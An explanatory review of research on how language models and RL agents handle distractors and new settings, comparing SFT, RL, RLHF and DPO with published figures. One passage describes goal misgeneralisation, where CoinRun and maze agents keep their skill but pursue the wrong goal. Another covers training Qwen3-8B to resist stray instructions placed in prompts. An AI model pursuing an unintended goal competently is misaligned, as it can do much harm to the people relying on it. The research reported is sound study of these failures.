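To see why this could help, suppose the apples problem includes the pears and all four of a model's answers end with "4 apples". Two answers use only the apples, while the other two first add the pears and reach 4 by luck. A reward for the final answer alone gives each answer 1 point, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If the developer adds 1 point for using the right facts, the scores become 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages before rescaling are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training now discourages the answers that used the pears. The added point resembles the neuroscientist's suggestion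 to mark the exact place where an answer went right or wrong.

During training, the extra reward steadily reduced the share of answers whose reasoning followed a distractor. This is good evidence that the reward works as intended, but it improved on ordinary RL by only about two points for each model in the table. The method also needs a reference for every training question, so a developer must know in advance which material is useful.

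It is harder to tell how much of the gain from RL comes from resistance to distraction. The comparison of methods doesn't include scores without distractors, and Lee and colleagues say their method improved performance without them too. On AIME problems, RL on final answers raised Qwen3-4B's score by 9.0 points with random documents as distractors, 9.3 with random chats and 12.8 with lookalike text. The similarity of these gains suggests that they came partly from the model getting better at mathematics. RL on final answers also barely helped the largest model.

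Whether SFT appears to help or harm depends on the model and the method of averaging. With random documents, the Llama model's published average fell from 11.6 to 8.9 after SFT, mainly because its score on one customer-service test fell from 1.7 to 1.1, but its ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3. There is stronger evidence that SFT harmed Qwen3-4B, because with lookalike text its score fell on all 11 tests.

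### Practice with harder distractors

SFT can work well when the training task closely matches the test. Yang and colleagues created GSM-DC, a benchmark in which a program writes arithmetic problems and controls the number of irrelevant facts. In one problem, Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. Arts Campus therefore has 4 × (3 + 1) = 16 Meat Markets. The benchmark keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1.

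The program also adds irrelevant facts, such as the number of Seafood Supermarkets, which equals the sum of the other three quantities. This fact uses the same names and numbers as the relevant ones, so a solver cannot tell from the wording alone that it is irrelevant and has to work out which quantities the question depends on.

Yang and colleagues first tested six existing models. They gave each model five worked examples and checked every step of its solutions. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to fifteen lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%. Distractors lowered scores more on problems with more steps.

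The paper models the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, it gives δ as about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. The second value cannot fit the five-step scores. It would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, between one distractor and fifteen, but the rate rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of about 1.4. The finding that longer problems are more vulnerable to distractors does not depend on the formula.

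The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems with worked solutions of up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in training and tested each version on problems of up to 22 steps. The percentage of problems with every step right was:

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, with distractors | 16–22 steps, clean |
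|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Few | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

The model trained without distractors lost more than half its score on problems of familiar length when distractors were added. Training with many distractors nearly closed this gap without harming performance on clean problems. Training with few distractors also narrowed the gap, but it lowered the score on clean problems by about 15 points. On longer problems, the models trained with few or a medium number of distractors did worse than the model trained without any.

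The reason for this dip is unclear, and the dip might not appear in a larger model. The experiment did not test starting with mild distractions and making them harder, as dog trainers do. The result suggests that a developer who trains a model with only a few mild distractors should check whether this has worsened its performance without them.

Yang and colleagues then added a process reward model, which scores each partial solution, to choose among several possible next steps. They trained it partly on examples with deliberate mistakes, including the use of irrelevant facts. The model trained with many distractors then improved from 18.6% to 24.2% on longer problems with distractors. This method does not change the policy, but it requires extra computation on every problem and separate examples of good and bad steps to train the scoring model.

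The longer problems came from the same program as the training problems, with the same sentence patterns and type of distractor. The results show that training can carry over to longer problems, but not whether the model could ignore a random document or a stray instruction.

### Whether practice carries over to other distractors

Su and colleagues tested a different kind of transfer. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 examples in which the real instruction and the text with stray instructions appeared in the same message. The reward was the share of the five criteria that an answer met, so an answer that obeyed one stray instruction and did everything else right earned 0.8. They then tested the model with that layout and two others:

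| Position of the real instruction | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the text | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| In a message after the text | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| In the system prompt, which a developer writes in advance | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The model improved most on a layout that was absent from its RL training, so it had not just learned to expect stray instructions in one place. It also did slightly better on two general tests of following instructions, which suggests that it had not learned to ignore all instructions. But the same process wrote the stray instructions for both training and testing, so the experiment did not test how the model would handle a different kind of distractor.

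Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, which studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with SFT on general questions, each with five documents. In one version, they replaced the least relevant documents with random ones.

At test time, they changed the documents in three ways. They replaced four of the five with random documents, as in the practice. They also skipped the step that sorts documents by relevance, or supplied 20 documents instead of five. The robustness figures in this table divide the score under each change by the ordinary score:

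| Questions | Training | Ordinary score | Random documents | No sorting | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| General | SFT | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| General | SFT with distractors | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Other subjects | None | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Other subjects | SFT | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Other subjects | SFT with distractors | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

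Practice with distractors helped mostly against the kind of noise the model had practised on. Compared with ordinary SFT, it raised robustness to random documents by 0.11 on general questions and 0.07 on other subjects. It raised robustness to the two changes that the model had not practised by between 0.01 and 0.03.

On general questions, much of the gain from training with distractors only reversed a loss caused by ordinary SFT, which had cut the model's robustness to random documents from 0.96 to 0.83. Training with distractors raised it to 0.94. On other subjects, the model trained with distractors was the most robust of the three but not the most accurate. Multiplying its ordinary score by its robustness to random documents gives about 0.47, compared with 0.51 for the model with no extra training.

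Test scores also depend on the answers a model imitates. The general questions came with very short answers, and training on them lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score on questions that need long answers from 0.52 to 0.42. When Misrahi and colleagues replaced the short answers with fuller ones written by another language model, the score rose to 0.61. They argue that the fuller answers were closer to how the model already wrote, so training changed less of what it could do. This may also help explain why RL did better than SFT in Lee and colleagues' tests, since a model in RL learns from its own answers.

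Distractor practice with these fuller answers also improved robustness to random documents, from 0.87 to 0.98 on general questions, but robustness to 20 documents fell from 0.95 to 0.91. One possible explanation is that random documents are easy to reject because they concern a different subject, and learning to reject them doesn't necessarily help a model choose among 20 documents that are all roughly on the right subject.

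These experiments suggest that training with distractors mostly teaches a model to resist the kinds it was trained on. This resistance can extend to longer problems, other subjects and new positions in the prompt, so the model learns more than particular distractors. There is little evidence yet that it extends to distractors that mislead in a different way. Lee and colleagues' results do not show whether it does, because their models were trained on all three kinds of distractor in the test, although the examples differed.

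None of these studies trained one model only on rewards and another only on penalties, so they do not show which signal better protects against distraction. A better experiment would train both models, leave one kind of distractor, such as lookalike text, out of training, and report scores without distractors before and after training. Researchers could also check whether training had weakened the intrusion heads. If the same heads respond to many kinds of distractor, as Kukreja and colleagues report, training that changed them might protect against kinds the model had not seen in training.

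## Tests in new settings

Some tests change the task itself instead of adding a distractor, with new levels of a game, a goal in a different place or new rules. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish two ways to fail such a test. An agent can lose its skill, for example by running into the first obstacle of an unfamiliar level. It can also keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralisation. They suggest that the second failure might be more dangerous, because a competent agent with the wrong goal can do much more harm than an incompetent one.

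### Losing the skill

Researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun to measure the first kind of failure. A program generates each level and puts deadly obstacles between the agent and the coin. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and then tested them on new levels. Every agent had the same total amount of practice. The percentage of levels solved was:

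| Training levels | Smaller network, familiar levels | Smaller network, new levels | Larger network, familiar levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every familiar level but only two-thirds of the new ones. The larger network almost closed this gap when trained on 4,000 levels, while the smaller one still had a gap of 1.7 points at 16,000. The improvement must have come from the greater variety of levels, because more practice can't explain it. The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a simple maze game, the agents needed about 64,000 levels to bring the gap below one point.

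Cobbe and colleagues also made some agents less predictable during training, either by overriding some of their moves at random or by giving them a larger entropy bonus. Both changes improved performance on new levels more than standard methods of preventing overfitting did. Penalties also kept language models' answers varied, so they might help in new settings for a similar reason, but their experiment did not test that.

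In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. In another test, agents trained on levels in a fixed order and restarted from the first level whenever they failed. They became competent at the early levels of most games but did very badly when the order was random, a failure that was almost undetectable from their training scores.

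### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun on ordinary levels, which always have the coin at the end. Training it on more of these levels would not have stopped it from running past the coin when the coin was somewhere else.

This problem can be hard to see from success rates alone. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, but probably got most of them only because they were in its path. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and when the trained agent missed the coin, it carried on to the right.

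Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and reported that the agent learned to find the coin anywhere in a level when it was trained on levels where the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20%.

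A little variation in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then let the cheese appear in a larger area around the corner during training, but the agent kept relying on location until this area was quite large.

In another game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was worthwhile. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. It had learned to value keys, which had only been useful for getting the reward.

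Replacing rewards with penalties would not have solved any of these problems. A developer could penalise an agent for reaching the end of a CoinRun level without the coin, but the penalty would never apply if the coin was always at the end. Either signal can correct the goal only if training includes situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different scores.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how to find those situations. They first proved that ordinary RL can miss them if they are rare. Suppose an agent can score at most 1 in any level, and the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels. An agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.02 points on average. Training that stops once the agent is within 0.03 of the best possible average could easily produce this agent.

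Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. A second program looks for levels where the agent's regret is greatest. An agent that ignores the coin has a regret of up to 1 when the coin is elsewhere, so the program would keep choosing those levels until the agent learned to find the coin. If an agent's regret is at most 0.03 in every level, its average score is within 0.03 of the best possible in any mixture of those levels, including mixtures that differ from the one used in training.

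The guarantee for regret-based training depends on nearly perfect training. In experiments with simple grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly sampled levels but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The method also needs access to situations that reveal a wrong goal, and a score that is correct in those situations. It would be harder to use for teaching a language model to give honest advice, for example, because the developer may not know the best possible score.

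### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Much of the debate about how language models handle new settings is over whether to train them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods by training Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changing the rules.

The first task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. With 4, 5, 7 and a king, one solution would be (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. In the test, the three face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards would need a different solution, such as (13 − 5) × (7 − 4). The prompt always stated the current rule.

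The second task, V-IRL, was to follow directions through real city streets. During training, the model chose compass directions such as "north" and "southeast". In the test, it had to use relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

The researchers gave the model some initial SFT, then continued from the same point with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. The scores under the new rules, in per cent, were:

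| Task | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered them all. But the improvements were modest, and even after RL the model failed about 85% of the card problems. The navigation figures count individual steps rather than complete routes. A model that gets 45% of steps right would complete a ten-step route only about 0.03% of the time if its mistakes were independent. On the image version, models trained with either method completed at most 1% of routes.

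RL helped more when only the appearance of the task changed. RL on black cards raised the model's score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. RL on routes in New York raised the model's success rate on a benchmark of routes from nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. This benchmark has only 18 routes. The model completed three before this training, 14 after RL and two after SFT, so the drop with SFT is a single route.

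The success of reinforcement learning (RL) depended on the initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, RL failed because the model's rambling answers made it impossible to extract a reward. RL also failed to restore performance under new rules when the initial SFT had severely overfitted the model. With ten rounds of checking, RL improved the score on the text version of the card game under the new rules by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 points with one round.

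SFT and RL also differed in several ways in this comparison. SFT used only correct answers supplied by an expert, while RL used the model's own answers, scored +5 for a correct solution and between −1 and −3 for various mistakes. The results can't show whether RL did better because of the penalties, the model's own answers or the chance to revise them.

### What the model had memorised

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mainly taught models to ignore part of the prompt. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, the model can learn to use 10 without reading the rule.

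They tested this with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told it to use other symbols. After SFT on answers alone, it solved none of the puzzles that required the new symbols. It solved 93% in a "fake" version, where the prompt still gave the new symbols but the scoring accepted only the old commands. The model could still play Sokoban but kept using the old commands.

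Their remedy was to vary the prompt during training. For Sokoban, they replaced the four commands with random words in every example. For the card game, they changed the values of the face cards. They also trained some models on examples with step-by-step reasoning instead of just answers. The percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved was:

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, new symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, all face cards = 5 | Cards, face cards = 11, 12, 13 |
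|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varying the prompts solved the problem with Sokoban commands. It also helped when face cards counted as 5, but barely helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested. That rule requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the model had not practised. The examples with reasoning did help there. Lin and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures.

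With both changes, SFT beat RL on every test in the table. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results, although RL did better on card problems with five cards instead of four, solving 37% to SFT's 23%. But the RL-trained Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so its RL run may not have been strong.

The reasoning examples also came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct solutions. The SFT models were therefore imitating a model that RL had already trained successfully, so the result doesn't clearly show that SFT works better than RL. It does show that a model can learn to handle new rules by imitation if good examples of reasoning are already available.

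### New ability or repaired damage

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) explain the card-game result differently, proposing that RL mostly restores abilities that too much SFT has damaged. They use "out of distribution" to mean general abilities that a model acquired in pretraining and that SFT did not target, whereas the term usually refers to tasks or settings that were not in training. By their definition, a method could appear to generalise well just because it does little damage to those abilities.

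The test was still the card game with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Llama-3.2-11B solved 17.52% of these problems at its best point early in SFT, 8.97% at the end of SFT and 15.38% after RL. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 19.67%, 17.09% and 19.66% at the same three points. Neither model did better after RL than at its best point during SFT.

This pattern fits their explanation, although the paper overstates Llama's recovery. It claims that RL restored up to 85% of the loss, but the published scores give (15.38 − 8.97)/(17.52 − 8.97), or 75%. Some of Qwen's fall could be chance, because it was less than three points and the researchers picked the early peak by its score on the new rules.

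Jin and colleagues also looked for the damage in the models' weights. A table of weights can be broken down into directions and the strength of each direction. SFT and RL rotated the directions but barely altered the strengths. Restoring the strongest 20% of directions to their earlier state recovered 70–80% of performance under the new rules. This supports a link between the rotation and the damage. It doesn't explain why RL helps, because SFT and RL rotated the directions by almost the same amounts in the layer the researchers plot.

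### Longer training and better examples

Jin and colleagues found that SFT at first improved performance on new rules and then reduced it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found nearly the reverse. They trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, checked reasoning and tested them on other subjects. Scores on coding, science and following instructions often fell early in training, then recovered and rose above their original level.

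The difference probably comes from the examples, because a model can quickly memorise short answers to card problems but needs much more training to learn long reasoning. At first, the models copied the length of the reasoning in the examples and tried unproductive approaches. Later, their answers became shorter and more accurate.

Ren and colleagues tested repetition by training Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways with the same number of updates. Eight passes through 2,500 examples raised its science score to 59.9%, compared with 46.8% after one pass through 20,000 examples. But when they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, scores fell on most tests, including mathematics.

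The quality of the examples mattered even more. Qwen3-14B-Base had these scores, in per cent, after training on different sets:

| Training examples | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
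| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A simple arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on a simple arithmetic game raised coding scores by six points, whereas training on poor mathematics solutions lowered them by 17. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking an answer and going back after a mistake carried over to other subjects. Researchers who used only the poor solutions could easily have concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does not generalise.

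The model also has to be strong enough for training in one subject to improve its results in another. Training on long mathematical reasoning raised the coding score of the 14-billion-parameter model by 17.6 points but that of the 8-billion-parameter model by only 1.9. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and seemed to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful habits. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

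These results make it hard to defend the general claim that SFT memorises. But although the SFT examples didn't include coding or science, the model could already do both to some extent. Its better scores may reflect better use of existing knowledge rather than an ability to follow a rule it has never seen.

### New combinations of known parts

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, control more carefully what is new. One of their tests is SCAN, in which a model turns commands into actions. The test commands combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that has learned "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should be able to turn "jump twice and turn left" into JUMP JUMP LTURN.

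They compared SFT with GRPO that started from a model with some SFT. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else. The percentage of correct answers was:

| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, RL | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.88 | 18.49 | 18.41 | 22.68 |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 78.06 | 79.13 |
| COGS, meanings of sentences | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.09 | 83.23 |
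| GeoQuery, new question structures | 50.36 | 52.48 | 73.65 | 75.27 |
| CFQ, database questions | 81.10 | 83.08 | 78.72 | 80.50 |

RL did better every time, usually by one to three points. The gains were largest on longer sequences, but both models still failed most of them. A more detailed reward, with credit for the right parts and structure, gave similar results overall.

RL's advantage almost disappeared when one of the models had ten attempts at each command. On longer SCAN sequences, it gave at least one right answer for 23.77% of commands after SFT and 23.81% after RL. RL had made the model more likely to give a correct combination first, but had hardly increased the number of combinations it could find. This is still an improvement for a user who sees only one answer.

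Fu and Liu also looked at wrong answers on two of the benchmarks. After SFT, these answers contained more of the three-token sequences common in the training answers. This is direct evidence that SFT encouraged the models to reuse familiar patterns and that RL reduced this tendency.

### Why RL might do better

One proposed cause is that in RL the model learns from its own outputs. Suppose an expert's answer contains a token that the model gives a probability of 0.01. SFT pushes that token's logit up by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 every time it uses the example. In RL, the model would write the token only once in 100 attempts on average, so a reward of 1 gives an average push of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. SFT can therefore make large changes that RL would make slowly or not at all. Lin and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) also traced SFT's weakness to a mismatch with on-policy RL, and improved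 generalisation by reweighting the SFT objective.

A model can't need to learn from its own outputs, though. Lin and colleagues' Llama model learned from reasoning written by a Qwen model, and with varied prompts it solved 89% of card problems under the 11, 12 and 13 rule, compared with 76% after RL. A cleaner test of the penalties would use RAFT, in which a model imitates only its own correct answers. If RAFT did as well as GRPO after a rule change, the penalties in GRPO would not explain its advantage. Xiong and colleagues compared the two only on mathematics tests, with no change of rules.

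A second explanation is that RL keeps the model close to its original state, so the model loses fewer abilities. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which RL changed models less than SFT did. In one, by Huan and colleagues, models trained with RL on mathematics also improved in other subjects, while SFT often made models worse at tasks that did not involve reasoning. But these studies compared whole training methods, so the smaller change could be a side effect of whatever made RL work better.

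Lin and colleagues tested closeness more directly by adding a penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. One version measured the change in weights and another the change in token probabilities. Both versions still trained on supplied answers, so any effect must come from staying close. The penalty improved on SFT with answers alone, but helped less than varied prompts when the instructions changed. It could also slightly reduce performance on the original task and on harder problems. Closeness seems to explain part of the difference. Their RL runs had no such explicit penalty, so any tendency to stay close must have come from the way RL learns.

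The training data may matter as well. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that process images and text, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap with RL. GRPO already filters out some problems, because a problem doesn't contribute to training when all of its sampled answers get the same score.

The last proposed cause is learning from negative examples. SFT on correct answers never directly discourages a mistake, while RL can penalise a familiar pattern when the model uses it where it doesn't apply. Fu and Liu's finding about copied sequences fits this explanation, but their RL models also learned from their own outputs, which could have had the same effect.

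Penalties cannot have taught Chu and colleagues' model the new card values directly. A king counted as 10 throughout training, so the model never received a penalty for counting it that way. At most, penalties could have preserved its ability to respond to a different rule. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included earlier mistakes and the checker's feedback, and the model still did badly under the new rules. But this training showed the model mistakes without making them less likely, so it did not test the effect of penalties.

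Tang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of negative examples. Both groups trained models with penalties alone and saw limited signs of an advantage on problems outside the training set. Unlike Chu and colleagues, neither group changed the rules of a task, so it remains unknown whether penalties make a model more likely to adapt to a rule change, such as a king now being worth 13.

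## Evidence from reinforcement learning from human feedback

Most of the language-model experiments so far relied on answers that a program could check. Developers use RLHF for qualities that a program cannot check, such as helpfulness and tact. Both the reward model and the language model are learned, so the reward model has to score new kinds of answers accurately and the language model has to respond well to unfamiliar prompts.

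### From comparisons to scores

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used for SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair in each ranking. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, so ranking collects comparisons efficiently. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the language model on 31,000 prompts. The reward model supplied the scores, so this step needed no new human labels.

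The Bradley-Terry formula turns comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula predicts that a person will prefer A with this probability:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Suppose A is a clear solution to the apples problem with a score of 1.2, and B is a curt one with a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. Training then compares this prediction with a real choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice, and the last two columns show how strongly training pushes each score:

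| Person's choice | Predicted probability | Loss | Push on A's score | Push on B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.37 | +0.31 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.17 | −0.69 | +0.69 |

The less probable a person's choice was under the reward model, the more training on it changes the model's scores. Such choices are common because people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

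A comparison shows which answer is better but not whether either is good. For example, a person may prefer the answer "Alice has 5 apples" to "Alice has 60 apples" even though both are wrong. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the predicted preference, so a score of zero does not mark the boundary between good and bad. Developers choose the zero point, often by setting the average score to zero. RL then uses each score only relative to an average or expected score, so RLHF is neither pure reward nor pure penalty.

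### The cost of leaving the original model

The reward model learned from answers that earlier versions of the language model wrote, so its scores are most trustworthy for similar answers. Developers therefore subtract a cost when the language model moves away from the SFT model it started from:

total reward = score − β × log(current probability of the answer / original probability)

The average of that logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved. The coefficient β scales the penalty. With β at 0.05, an answer that has become 20 times as likely has its reward reduced by 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15. An answer that has become half as likely has its reward increased by about 0.03, so the "KL penalty" can also act as a reward.

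Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that would maximise this total. It multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model wrote only answers A and B from the apples example, and wrote them equally often:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
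| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.4 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 9 million |

When β is 1, the model writes each answer as often as people prefer it. When β is 0.05, it almost never writes B, even though 31% of people would choose it. Real training usually stops well short of this ideal policy, and the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. But the table shows that RLHF can turn a mild preference into near-certainty even when the reward model has no errors.

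### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but needs neither a separate reward model nor RL. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the ideal policy to express an answer's score in terms of probabilities:

score = β × log(current probability / original probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The language model can then act as its own reward model, and training adjusts its probabilities until they predict people's choices.

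Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. That weight is largest when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the gap in favour of the preferred answer grows. Suppose β is 0.5. At the start, both answers have their original probabilities, so the model gives each a 50% chance of being the preferred one. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the predicted chance of the right choice rises to two-thirds, and the weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

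The shrinking weight matters because DPO normally trains on stored answers, where repeated penalties can make training unstable. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate. With it, DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO in their tests on controlling sentiment, writing summaries and answering single questions, which used models with at most 6 billion parameters.

The update controls only the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, although Rafailov and colleagues describe it as making preferred answers more likely. Preferred answers can therefore become less likely during training, an effect that Razin and colleagues found and called likelihood displacement.

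### InstructGPT on unfamiliar instructions

InstructGPT gave early evidence that training on human preferences could carry over to new requests. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

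Contractors who had provided no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. The model had therefore learned more than the preferences of the people who trained it, although Ouyang and colleagues warn that broader groups of users might judge it differently.

The customers' prompts were new but came from the same service as the training prompts. A harder test used requests that were rare in training. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise and answer questions about computer code. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general notion of following instructions.

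This part of the evidence is thin because the researchers looked at examples of these abilities instead of measuring a success rate. GPT-3 had also seen other languages and code in pretraining, and InstructGPT had been through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the examples can't show which stage was responsible. InstructGPT also failed at simpler things. It sometimes accepted a false premise in a question, made up facts or hedged at length when a short answer would do.

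RL also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard language tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL updates, and contractors liked the answers just as much. A model may need continued training on its old tasks while it learns new behaviour.

### Comparing SFT and RLHF on new inputs

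*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) separated the stages that InstructGPT had combined. It compared two versions of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and then RLHF. It also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This method uses human preferences without changing the language model's weights, so it helps separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of RL.

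For the summarising task, the models learned from Reddit posts, and the researchers tested them on news articles. For instruction following, the models learned from instructions written by a language model. The researchers tested them on AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions from other datasets, and on a harder set of instructions with several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4, another language model, judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer.

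| Test on new inputs | Order of scores, best first | Drop from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
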